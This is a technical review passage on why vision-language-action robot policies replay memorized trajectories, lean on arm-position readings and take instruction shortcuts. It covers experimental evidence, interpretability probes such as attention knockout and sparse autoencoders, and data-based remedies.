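Zhang and colleagues' trials share few objects, which makes them less informative than the number of trials suggests. In a larger run of 500 trials across all ten Object tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the moved object 22% of the time. It always reached the cream cheese and never reached six of the other objects, so a different selection of objects could have produced a much higher or lower average. All of these tests took place in simulation, with one trained version of each policy.

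### How far to move the object

Moving an object only a short distance can make a policy look better at finding objects than it is. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in a LIBERO-Goal scene by different distances and left their old places empty. When the object had moved less than 20 cm, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached it in 100% of trials, $\pi_0$-FAST in 80% and $\pi_0$ in 42.5%. Beyond 30 cm, the rates were 24%, 3% and 0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an arm heading for the old place can still adjust toward an object close to its path. A test for visual grounding should therefore include moving objects large distances within the arm's reach.

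A robot can recover from a wrong first grasp, so recording only that grasp doesn't always show whether it completed the task. After the bowl had moved 22.5 cm, $\pi_{0.5}$ grasped at it first in only 2 of 10 trials but completed the task in 5. Success rates don't show where a failed trial went wrong. In LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects, SmolVLA completed no task on either Object or Spatial. On Object it never reached the requested object, but on Spatial it reached the right bowl in 88.8% of trials and failed afterwards.

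### Words linked to movements

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related test with two objects, one above the other. The instruction identified the target by position ("top" or "bottom") or by color ("red" or "blue"). In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was on top.

GR00T-N1.6, one of three VLAs tested, grasped the correct object in 100% of trials with position words but in only 5% for each color. A policy that ignored the instruction and always took the upper object would score 100% for one color and 0% for the other. GR00T-N1.6 scored far below 50% for both colors, although it could grasp objects in both positions, so it must have used the color words as signals to move up or down. This is a form of the instruction shortcut.

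Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object. It was correct in 95% of trials when told "red", which was on top, and in 45% when told "blue". With position words, it scored 100% for "top" and 30% for "bottom". $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 70% for "red" and 35% for "blue", and it often stalled. The paper suggests that the movement linked to the word and the movement toward the visible object cancelled each other out. If so, the cue also causes some of the failures in crossed trials where the robot doesn't take the shortcut, so a tester should check the videos for hesitation before attributing these failures to a lack of skill.

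## Detecting and reducing reliance on memorized trajectories and arm position

An arm that returns to an object's old position may be replaying a motion from its training data. A policy that does this outputs the chunk of actions that followed similar camera images and a similar arm pose in a demonstration. When the chunk ends, the new images may match a different demonstration. The policy can therefore switch between recorded motions as the scene changes, but it cannot produce a motion between two of them.

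### Why diffusion training can produce replay

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that diffusion policies work this way when they learn from few demonstrations. A diffusion policy produces an action chunk by removing noise step by step, much like the flow-matching expert in $\pi_0$. Developers typically train a policy with over 100 million parameters on 50 to 200 demonstrations. They also keep training long after the loss on held-out demonstrations starts to rise, which is normally a sign of overfitting.

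The training loss makes this proposal plausible. For a finite set of demonstrations, one can write down the best possible denoiser exactly, and Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, extend the formula to new observations. Take a blend of action and noise $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$, as in $\pi_0$. Leaving out some extra smoothing, their estimate of the clean chunk is an average of the demonstrated chunks $A_i$ with weights

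$$w_i\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert A^\tau-\tau A_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\tau)^2}-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ describes the current observation, $z_i$ the one recorded with chunk $i$, and $h$ sets how close two observations must be to count as similar. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the first denominator shrinks to zero, so one demonstrated chunk gets nearly all the weight and the output is a copy of it. If only one recorded observation is close to the current one, its chunk gets most of the weight from the start.

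A real network fits this loss imperfectly, and its errors can smooth the output into actions that are not in the training data. Only experiments can therefore show how much a trained policy copies that data.

### The cup-grasping experiment

He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 evenly spaced positions. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. To measure copying, they compared the robot's path with the two nearest training paths:

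$$S=1-\frac{d(\text{robot},\text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest},\text{second nearest})},$$

where $d$ is the average distance between matching points. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two training paths scores 0.5.

When the cup stood between training positions, the robot closely followed the training path for one of the neighboring positions. It also stayed close to a training path when the team slid the cup out of the fixed camera's view, added objects, changed the lighting, or replaced that camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. With unfamiliar images, the policy tended to fall back on the same one or two paths.

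The cat-and-dog test shows that the policy still follows its stored motions when shown a meaningless image. It doesn't show how the policy picks a motion, and the wrist camera may still have provided a normal view. The score measures only copying, so a useless motion can still score high.

The team then built an explicit version, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). An image encoder converts every training frame into a vector. At run time, ALT finds the stored vector most similar to that of the current image and plays back the actions recorded after the matching frame. If the similarity of the best match falls below a threshold, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar, and the robot can stop.

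On the real robot, ALT and the diffusion policy both succeeded in 100% of trials at the training positions, while a lookup based on raw pixels succeeded in 63.3%. ALT needed 0.009 seconds per prediction and 45.5 MB of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. A robot can pass this test just by copying demonstrations, because every cup stood where one had stood in a demonstration. The result shows that a lookup table is enough in that situation, but it doesn't show that the two policies would behave alike elsewhere.

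### Larger datasets and pretrained policies

The real-robot evidence for the lookup claim comes from 30 demonstrations. He and colleagues add two simulated benchmarks in a later workshop version and state that ALT will probably not scale to large datasets. They also expect diffusion policies to generalize more as datasets grow. The first version includes a toy experiment in which a 9.5-million-parameter network learned to generate points on the outline of a star. The network reproduced its training points when trained on 20 points, but learned the whole outline when trained on 100,000.

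Simple copying also fails on harder tasks. Mishra and Manchester tested a policy that repeats the action recorded for the nearest observation, on simulated tasks where the policy receives exact object positions instead of images. It succeeded in 2% of trials at moving a can, while two neural diffusion policies succeeded in 96% and 100%. On a two-armed transport task, it succeeded in 1%, compared with 82% and 84% for the diffusion policies. Mishra and Manchester's own formula, which blends similar demonstrations, reached 29% and 59% on these tasks. ALT's learned encoder might find better matches than this nearest-neighbor policy, but the gap suggests that neural diffusion policies do more than copy the nearest example.

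*Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a 2026 version of the study that compares three policies on the same data, provides the most direct evidence against extending the claim to large VLAs. The diffusion policy copied training trajectories. ACT, a smaller transformer policy that also predicts action chunks, interpolated between them but coped poorly with unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a pretrained VLA, also interpolated and coped well with unfamiliar scenes. Slides by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behavior in those scenes a little more cautiously, as a mix of interpolation and memorization. Pretraining therefore seems to reduce copying without eliminating it, and fine-tuned VLAs can still use the instruction as a shortcut to an object's old location.

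### Why the arm's pose invites replay

If all demonstrations start from similar poses and follow similar paths, the arm's pose shows how far along the path it is, and so what comes next. Write $s$ for proprioception and $v$ for the images. Treating actions as discrete, the information that the images add about the action is limited by

$$I(v;a\mid s)\le H(a\mid s).$$

When the pose nearly determines the next action, the right-hand side is close to zero, and using the images barely lowers the training loss.

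Suppose a pen lies on a table 80 cm high, and the robot must grasp it with its fingertips 1 cm above the tabletop. In every demonstration, the fingertips start 101 cm above the floor, descend 2 cm per step and close at 81 cm. The rules "close when the measured height is 81 cm" and "close when the image shows the fingertips 1 cm above the table" both fit these data perfectly.

If the table is raised by 10 cm, the fingertips should stop at 91 cm, after five steps. A policy that follows the height reading continues toward 81 cm and hits the tabletop at 90 cm. A policy that gives the reading and the image equal weight would aim for 86 cm and also hit the table. If the table is lowered by 10 cm instead, the policy that follows the height reading closes its gripper 10 cm too high and grasps nothing.

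Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, using $\pi_0$ fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder on an 80 cm table. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none of 60 trials at 72 and 90 cm. They then shifted the arm's height reading to compensate for the change in table height, and the robot succeeded in all 60. The scene was the same with and without the shift, so the height reading must have caused the failures. Anyone who can edit a policy's inputs can repeat this test.

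Training vision and proprioception together may make the problem worse. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, point out that the image encoder and the proprioception encoder learn from the same prediction error. A closing gripper changes only a few pixels but clearly changes the gripper reading, so proprioception reduces the error faster and leaves little of it for the image encoder to learn from.

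To find out when this matters, they ran an image-only policy on a simulated assembly task and let a policy with both inputs take over for ten time steps. A takeover during steady movement had little effect. Success fell noticeably when the takeover happened while the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together, the stages when object positions matter most.

### Symptoms of replay

A closed gripper usually means that the robot has picked something up, so a policy that relies on proprioception may continue with the task even when the gripper is empty. Li, Li and colleagues tested this with $\pi_0$ in *ReViP* (2026) by making the gripper close too early, near the cup, in a real cup-moving task. The robot carried on to the destination with an empty gripper in 46 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in 4. When they set the proprioceptive inputs to zero, it went back in 33.

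The starting pose can also determine which movement the policy selects. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) studied GR00T-based policies that control a simulated humanoid robot picking up an apple on its left or right. An early version of the training data paired each of two starting poses with one side, which made the pose a spurious cue for the apple's location. In tests, one starting pose repeatedly led the robot to favor its right hand even when the apple was on its left. Swapping the angles of only two right-arm joints between two starting poses could switch the preferred hand in either direction.

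Jung and Park measure this preference before the grasp, from the amount of movement that the policy commands on each side:

$$H=\frac{A_R-A_L}{A_R+A_L}.$$

They average $H$ separately over trials with the apple on the left and on the right. The mean of the two averages gives the bias toward one hand, and half their difference gives the response to the apple's position. If the average is 0.5 with the apple on the left and 0.7 with it on the right, the bias is 0.6 and the response is only 0.1, so the right arm does most of the moving wherever the apple is.

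Changing the joints also changes the camera images, so neither this experiment nor the LIBERO-Plus tests with changed starting poses can separate the effect of the joint readings from that of the arm's appearance. Either way, an unfamiliar pose matches no recorded moment well, so a policy that replays motions may begin the wrong one or begin in the wrong place.

The table lists symptoms that a tester can look for. Each can have another cause.

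| Symptom | How to test for it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The arm follows the same path after the target moves | Move the target far from its old place and compute $S$ | The target is hidden or hard to recognize |
| The gripper closes on empty air | Change the table height and check whether the gripper closes at the old height | The policy misjudges distance in the image |
| The arm continues without the object | Close the gripper early, or take the object away during the carry | No camera shows that the gripper is empty |
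| The policy fails from a new starting pose | Keep the objects fixed, vary the pose, and shift the readings separately where possible | The new pose requires a movement the policy never learned |

Shifting the readings is the most informative of these tests because it leaves the physical scene unchanged. A later section covers internal features tied to memorized motions.

### Removing proprioception

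The simplest remedy is to train a policy that receives only images and, where needed, an instruction. Zhao and colleagues call this a state-free policy. In their real-robot tests, removing proprioception raised average success from 0% to 85% at new table heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. The horizontal tests mostly moved the destination, such as the pen holder, by 5 or 10 cm. At the training positions, success stayed between 93% and 100% on all five tasks.

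This worked only when the policy predicted movements relative to the gripper's current pose, such as "2 cm down". With absolute gripper positions, the action encodes the old height. Relative joint movements also fail, because the same joint rotation moves the gripper differently in different arm poses. For example, turning a 30 cm forearm by 10 degrees moves the gripper about 5 cm vertically if the forearm is horizontal, but about 5 cm sideways if it points straight down. On the pen task, the absolute formats and relative joint movements all gave 100% success at the training positions and 0% at new ones.

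The policy's cameras also need to capture everything relevant to the task. The main set-up used two wide-angle cameras, one above the gripper and one below, each covering about 120 by 120 degrees. The table shows success rates in percent for state-free policies on the pen task, with 60 trials per score.

| Cameras | New heights | New horizontal positions |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 21.7 | 13.3 |
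| Overhead and one normal wrist camera | 86.7 | 26.7 |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98.3 | 58.3 |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100 | 100 |

Removing the overhead camera helped even more in harder tests, raising success from 0% to 100% with the table at 100 cm. An overhead image shows where the arm and the table are, so the policy can still link positions to memorized movements without joint readings. Wrist-camera images change much less, because the gripper can approach a raised table until the view looks as it did in training.

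Zhao and colleagues' tests don't establish their conclusion that removing proprioception forces the policy to understand the task environment more deeply. A lookup table that matched wrist images to stored relative movements could also succeed at a new table height, because replaying a movement such as "2 cm down" is correct wherever the wrist images match.

Losing proprioception should hurt a policy most when the images do not show the gripper's exact position or when something blocks the view. Lu and colleagues found that image-only policies succeeded in 43.6% of trials at threading, which requires precision, and 63.2% at a pushing task in which a wall hides the target area. But simply adding proprioception lowered these scores to 33.2% and 54.4%. Three of the four methods they tried for balancing the two inputs raised both scores above the image-only level.

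Li and colleagues report a larger drop, with $\pi_0$'s success on the cup task under normal conditions falling from 70% to 40% without its proprioceptive inputs. But they set the inputs to zero in a policy trained to use them, so the unfamiliar zeros may have disrupted its movements. When Zhao and colleagues instead fine-tuned $\pi_0$ without proprioception from the start, its success on LIBERO was 94.5%, compared with 93.8% with proprioception. However, their state-free policies may need more fine-tuning for a new background, and the idle arm of a two-armed robot sometimes moves unexpectedly.

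### Keeping proprioception but limiting its influence

A milder remedy is to make the readings less reliable during training. Zhao and colleagues added random errors of up to 5 cm to the height reading. With the wide-angle cameras, this raised the original $\pi_0$ policy's success at new heights from 0% to 63.3%, compared with 98.3% for the state-free version. Recording demonstrations at heights from 75 to 84 cm raised it only to 11.7%, though both test heights lay outside that range. Adding demonstrations worked better in Jung and Park's study, where new ones near a starting pose at which the policy had done poorly raised success there from 30% to 75%.

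Lu and colleagues instead slow the learning of the proprioception encoder when the robot changes from one motion to another. Their method, GAP, first divides each demonstration into stretches of steady movement. A small network then estimates the probability $\rho$ that a given time step belongs to a change of motion. The encoder's weights $\omega_s$ are updated by

$$\omega_s\leftarrow\omega_s-\lambda(1-\rho)\,\eta\,\nabla_{\omega_s}\mathcal{L},$$

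where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The image encoder learns at its usual rate, and the finished policy uses both inputs without any extra computation. The table gives success rates in percent. The averages cover eight simulated tasks in which the objects' positions varied but the gripper always started in the same place.

| Inputs and training | Average | Threading | Pushing past a wall |
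|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 72.6 | 43.6 | 63.2 |
| Images and proprioception | 62.8 | 33.2 | 54.4 |
| Both, with proprioception randomly hidden in training | 73.3 | 47.2 | 79.2 |
| Both, with GAP | 80.7 | 53.0 | 73.6 |

GAP had the best average, although random hiding did better on the pushing task. GAP also did better when the objects' positions were drawn from a different range than in training, averaging 69% over four simulated tasks, compared with 58% for images only and 43% for images and proprioception with ordinary training. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Octo, a general-purpose policy, adding proprioception lowered its average from 83% to 73%, and GAP raised it to 90%.

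It is less clear that the timing of the adjustment produces these gains. The printed algorithm averages $\rho$ over each training batch of 128 randomly chosen samples. This average would vary little between batches, so the method as printed would mostly slow the proprioception encoder's learning by a constant factor. Comparing the method with a fixed, lower learning rate for that encoder would show whether detecting changes of motion matters.

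*ReViP* leaves proprioception unchanged and strengthens the visual input instead. A second vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, examines the current images and the instruction and works out the stage of the task, for example that the gripper has dropped the cream cheese. ReViP converts this model's internal vectors into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which adjust the policy's image and word vectors $P$:

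$$\tilde P=P+\alpha(\gamma\odot P+\beta),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned strength and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Li and colleagues report a 26% gain over $\pi_0$ on eight simulated tasks in which they dropped the object, swapped it with a distractor, or moved both the object and its destination. The second model must run alongside the policy, which adds computation. It also gives the policy new information about the scene, so the gain does not by itself show that the policy relies less on proprioception.

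## Looking inside the model for the shortcut

When $\pi_{0.5}$ reaches for the spot where the butter used to stand, its movement doesn't show whether the network has located the butter in the current image. The network may not have located it, or may have located it without this affecting the action. The butter's current position may also affect the action, but with a stronger signal for the old spot overriding it. The remedy depends on which of these is true. If the policy can't locate the butter, it has to learn to, but if a stronger signal is overriding the butter's position, weakening that signal may be enough.

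Researchers tell these cases apart by reading and altering the network's internal vectors. A transformer keeps one vector, called a token, for each image patch, each piece of the instruction and each action it is about to output. In every layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights, called attention weights, that add up to 1. Tokens exchange information only in this way, so blocking attention between two groups of tokens cuts the direct connection between them.

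### Action margin and language share

A crossed test can take hundreds of trials. Gerigk and colleagues propose a measure, the action margin, that needs none. They give the network the opening images of the training demonstrations and average its action tokens in the last layer into one vector $h$. Averaging $h$ over all the images from one task, with that task's own instruction, gives a centroid for each of the two trained pairings. They then combine one task's images with the other task's instruction and measure which centroid the new vector is closer to:

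$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

Here $c_{\text{task}}$ is the centroid that shares the instruction and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the one that shares the visual cue. The margin ranges from −1 (full agreement with the instruction) to 1 (full agreement with the cue). For example, if $h$ is 3 from the task centroid and 1 from the cue centroid, and the centroids are 4 apart, the margin is $(3-1)/4=0.5$, so the planned action is closer to the one the cue suggests.

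Gerigk and colleagues computed the margin for seven policies at three differences in camera angle and compared it with the shortcut rate in actual trials. Across these 21 combinations, Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.83. If there were no ties, about nine in ten pairs of combinations were in the same order on both measures. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 21 independent cases would provide, because each policy appears three times.

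The margin can reduce the robot time needed to choose between policies, but the tester must already suspect a particular cue. The margin also doesn't predict success, because a policy such as SmolVLA can avoid the shortcut and still fail most crossed trials.

A related measure, language share, compares how far the instruction and the cue each move the planned action. Write $h_{T,Z}$ for the average vector with instruction $T$ and cue $Z$, and let $u$ be the direction from $h_{B,B}$ to $h_{A,A}$, the centroids of the two trained pairings. With equally many images for each cue, the effects of changing the instruction and changing the cue are

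$$S_L=\tfrac12\big\langle (h_{A,A}-h_{B,A})+(h_{A,B}-h_{B,B}),\,u\big\rangle,$$

$$S_V=\tfrac12\big\langle (h_{A,A}-h_{A,B})+(h_{B,A}-h_{B,B}),\,u\big\rangle,$$

and language share is $|S_L|/(|S_L|+|S_V|)$. The two effects always add up to the distance between the centroids. If that distance is 4 and changing the instruction accounts for 1 of it, changing the cue accounts for the other 3 and the language share is 0.25. The absolute values can hide a problem, because a policy that the instruction moves in the wrong direction still gets a positive share.

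Researchers can also track a policy's language share during training. Gerigk and colleagues found that ordinary training on the two paired tasks raised language share too little or even lowered it. SmolVLA and $\pi_0$ started with a higher share when they had previously been trained on other robot data. This fits the earlier finding that SmolVLA was less prone to the shortcut with its pretrained action expert.

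### Attention knockout

The action margin shows which way the finished plan leans, but not where in the network the lean comes from. To find out, Gerigk and colleagues used attention knockout. They pick one layer and one source of information, such as the image tokens, and stop the action tokens from attending to that source in that layer. The remaining attention weights are scaled up so that they again add up to 1. The network then finishes its computation, and the change in the margin is

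$$\Delta m=m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{knockout}}.$$

If blocking the images lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.1, then $\Delta m=0.4$, so in this layer the images were moving the action toward the cue. A negative value means the source was moving the action toward the instructed task. Gerigk and colleagues repeated this for every layer and for four sources: the images, the instruction, the robot's state and the other action tokens. They averaged the results over the first ten frames of each trajectory.

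In $\pi_0$, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA, the images moved the action toward the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction largely reversed this shift in later layers. In the policies more prone to the shortcut, the instruction had only a weak corrective effect or even moved the action further toward the cue. A policy can therefore respond to a spurious cue in its early layers and still do the right task if later layers correct for it.

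Rescaling the attention weights makes the margin harder to interpret. Suppose an action token gives 60% of its attention to the images, 10% to the instruction and 30% to other action tokens. Blocking the images raises the instruction's share to 25%, so a lower margin may partly reflect the extra attention to the instruction. Knockout also blocks the images in only one layer at a time, so the action tokens can still attend to them in the other layers. A small effect in each layer therefore doesn't prove that the images have little influence overall.

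How one removes information can matter as much as what one removes. In a test on ten tasks, *VLA-Trace* hid the robot's body in the camera image. The average success rate was 97.8% with the robot blacked out, but 63.2% with background painted over it. The black patch still shows the arm's outline, which the policy can probably use to locate the arm.

### Two routes from the instruction to the action

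Zhang and colleagues used similar blocking to find out why $\pi_{0.5}$ so often returns to an object's old place. They first checked whether the network connects the object's name with the object in the image. After the object had moved, attention from the tokens for its name to its image patches was 6.4 times that to an average patch. When the instruction named another object, the ratio fell to 1.3. The network therefore seems to locate the object, although the arm usually goes elsewhere.

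In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction can reach the action tokens by two routes. In the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction tokens, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. This route can mark the patches that show the butter. In the direct pathway, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in all layers and ran the policy in five tasks where the requested object had swapped places with another.

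The next table shows where the gripper first closed in 200 trials. In LIBERO's Object suite, the object to be fetched is always at one of two spots during training. As in the stricter count earlier, a grasp at the other training spot doesn't count as reaching the moved object, though the trial can still count as a completed task.

| Policy | Blocked route | Moved object | Its old place | The other training spot | Elsewhere | Tasks completed |
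|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| | Grounding | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| | Direct | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| | Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |
| $\pi_0$ | None | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | Grounding | 0 | 126 | 72 | 2 | 22 |
| | Direct | 0 | 198 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| | Both | 2 | 128 | 69 | 1 | 19 |

Blocking the grounding pathway in $\pi_{0.5}$ reduced the number of reaches from 29 to 0, so the object's position already influences the action. Blocking the direct pathway instead raised the number from 29 to 64, so this pathway often overrides the influence of the object's position.

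Blocking attention could also simply damage the policy, which would hurt its performance in familiar scenes too. With the direct pathway blocked, $\pi_{0.5}$ still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes and completed the task in 196, the same number as with nothing blocked. In a repeat with 250 trials per condition, it reached the object in familiar scenes 213 times with the grounding pathway blocked and 249 times with the direct pathway blocked. Either pathway is usually enough when the object is in its original position, because both lead the policy there. The repeat also confirmed the effect on moved objects, which the policy reached 35 times with nothing blocked, 0 times with the grounding pathway blocked, and 71 times with the direct pathway blocked.

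This explains why tests in familiar scenes can miss the conflict. According to Zhang and colleagues, *VLA-Trace* had already blocked the action expert's direct access to the instruction on the original LIBERO tasks and found little effect on success, while disrupting the exchange between images and words could lower success far more. Those results alone would make the direct pathway look harmless.

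Zhang and colleagues also tested what the direct pathway carries by letting the action tokens read an instruction for a different object. In the orange juice task, when the image tokens could not read any instruction, all 50 first grasps went to the other object's training place. When neither the action tokens nor the image tokens could read an instruction, 30 went there. The direct pathway thus seems to carry a memorized place for the named object, which is the instruction shortcut.

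Removing the direct pathway doesn't completely stop the arm from going to familiar places. With both routes blocked, the action tokens receive no information about the request, yet 160 of the 200 first grasps were at one of the two training spots, so the images alone must be enough to send the arm there. The routes also aren't fully separate, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the images when the action tokens attend to them.

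The experiment also shows why attention weights are a poor measure of influence. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches to the moved object, but the action tokens' attention to that object's patches hardly changed. Similarly, when Gerigk and colleagues trained policies to attend less to images (a method covered in a later section), $\pi_0$ still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials.

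### Why $\pi_0$ responds differently

Neither cut makes $\pi_0$ go to the moved object. With the direct pathway blocked, it went to the object's old location in 198 of 200 trials, compared with 197 when nothing was blocked. The tokens that name the object give it only 0.8 times the attention they give an average image patch, so $\pi_0$ seems to have little visual grounding for the shortcut to override.

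A second measurement supports this. Zhang and colleagues changed only the object's name in the instruction and recorded how much each image token changed. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the tokens showing the two named objects typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image. In $\pi_0$, they changed only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much. Blocking attention from the image tokens to the instruction therefore removes a useful signal from $\pi_{0.5}$ but not from $\pi_0$.

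Both policies started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, in which the tokens naming an object still attend to it after it has been moved. After training on general robot data, but before any fine-tuning on LIBERO, $\pi_{0.5}$ still had this ability but $\pi_0$ had lost it. More careful fine-tuning on LIBERO might therefore be enough to preserve grounding in $\pi_{0.5}$, while $\pi_0$ would have to regain it. The comparison doesn't show which part of the earlier robot training caused the difference.

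$\pi_0$ also completed 22 tasks with the grounding pathway blocked, compared with none before. The arm had switched to the other training spot in 72 trials, and the requested object happened to be there in 31 of them, so the extra completions are not evidence that the policy improved.

Grounding also varies between objects within one policy. In $\pi_{0.5}$, naming the BBQ sauce draws no more attention to it than naming other objects does, and strengthening the grounding pathway did not help the arm reach it in the swap test. A policy may therefore be unable to locate one object while it encodes the position of another without using it. These cuts were tested on only two policies in simulated LIBERO scenes, so other architectures may behave differently.

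### Replaying the activations of another task

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, altered the network more drastically. They recorded the internal vectors, or activations, of $\pi_{0.5}$ during one task. Then they ran the policy in another scene with another instruction and overwrote its action tokens with the recorded activations at every time step. By their measure, which compares the direction of the commanded movements, the robot followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. It completed the instructed task in only 2.6%. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

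Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy contains motor programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. The 99.6% result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, just before the network outputs its actions. Replacing all the action tokens there is close to replaying the recorded actions, and a replay would send the robot to the old coordinates no matter how the policy had originally chosen them.

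Their test on a real UR10e arm has the same difficulty. They moved an object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording, and with the recorded activations the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without those activations, the same policy went to the new position, so the normal policy was evidently using its cameras for movements of this size.

The override rate also differed between architectures. It was 52.1% for SmolVLA, 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 99.8% for X-VLA. GR00T's rate fell to 6.7% when Grant and colleagues compared the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded actions, and X-VLA's rate excludes the 60% of time steps in which its actions resembled both tasks about equally.

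In another experiment, they edited the vision-language model's tokens at the positions of the instruction while the instruction itself was missing. In four of five architectures, this restored the choice of task, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. So the vision-language part can determine the goal even though the action expert produces the movement.

Grant and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the network's vectors. The probes identified the type of prompt the policy had received with over 99% accuracy, even where the prompt barely affected behavior, so a network can represent information without acting on it. This accuracy doesn't show that the network understood the request, because some types were easy to recognize, such as an empty prompt or one beginning with "don't".

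Probing for the requested object itself would give better evidence that the policy has knowledge it doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues cite *Encoded but Not in Control*, a 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues in which the target's identity could still be decoded while the arm was reaching for another object. But a successful probe doesn't show whether the information is unused or overridden, which can only be determined by changing the information and observing the action.

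### Searching for memorized features

The methods so far start from a suspected cue or route. A sparse autoencoder offers a more open-ended search. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a single number in a network's vectors rarely has a meaning that a person could name, because many overlapping quantities share the same numbers. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector $x$ from a few of them:

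$$x\approx\hat x=b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. Grant and colleagues' autoencoders allow only 64 features to be active at a time. Researchers can then check when a feature is active, for example whenever the gripper closes, and strengthen or remove it to see whether the robot's behavior changes.

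In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used this method to study why fine-tuned VLAs often fail with new objects, scenes and instructions. They found features for basic movements and for meanings, but also features tied to particular training episodes. Changing the strength of features altered what the robot did. They report that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorization, while larger datasets and knowledge insulation promote general features. Knowledge insulation keeps the action expert's training from altering the vision-language model. The result for small datasets agrees with the behavioral evidence that policies copy trajectories more when they have few demonstrations.

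Swann and colleagues use a classifier to separate general features from memorized ones based on when the features are active. *Beyond Task Success* adopts four of their measurements: the share of episodes in which a feature appears, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it is. It adds three more and trains the classifier on hand-checked features. A feature that stays on through most of a single demonstration would look memorized, while one that appears briefly in many episodes would look general.

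Such statistics can mislead. If only one demonstration involves turning a knob, a general feature for knobs would be active only in that demonstration. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead scores features against events in the robot's behavior that it identifies without the autoencoder. It also warns that the features may not separate concepts perfectly.

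An autoencoder can also lose information that the policy needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged the 50 action tokens of $\pi_{0.5}$ and passed the average through an autoencoder, the reconstruction captured over 95% of the variance. But putting that reconstruction back into the network cut success on LIBERO from 89.9% to 3.3%. A tester should therefore run the policy with reconstructed activations before trusting the features. Removing a single feature is also inconclusive. It had no effect in 28 to 92% of the concept and task combinations that Grant and colleagues tested, probably because several features carry the same information.

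The hardest problem in using an autoencoder to find shortcuts is that its features reflect the correlations in its data. If the butter is always in the same place, a feature that is active whenever the robot fetches butter could represent the butter or the place. Grant and colleagues point out that strengthening the feature can't show which one it represents. Moving the butter and recording activations again could show this, since a feature for the butter should still be active when the robot fetches it from the new place, while a feature for the old place should not.

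## Changing the demonstrations to break the correlation

A policy can learn a shortcut only if some cue predicts the task in its training data, so one remedy is to change the data until the cue no longer predicts the task. If every task appears equally often with every camera and background, a policy that chooses the task by camera or background has a higher training loss than one that follows the instruction. Developers can film new demonstrations, edit existing images, attach several instructions to one scene, or remove demonstrations that support the cue.

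### Varying the camera angles in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested how a dataset's composition affects the shortcut, using tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite. They removed the second bowl from the scene so that the tasks differed only in where the remaining bowl started. They then split the tasks into two groups, each with its own range of camera angles. They rendered each of the 50 recorded trajectories per task from four random angles in its group's range, for a total of 200 demonstrations per task. In the crossed tests, the policy saw one group's bowl positions from the other group's camera angles.

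Xing and colleagues varied the width of each camera range, the distance between the two ranges, the number of bowl positions per group (from one to five) and whether the two groups' positions were mixed together on the table. Wider ranges and a smaller distance between them weakened the shortcut in a diffusion policy, MiniVLA and $\pi_0$, and crossed success rose from zero. Adding bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy. They suggest this is because the diffusion policy takes no instruction, but its architecture also differs from that of the VLAs.

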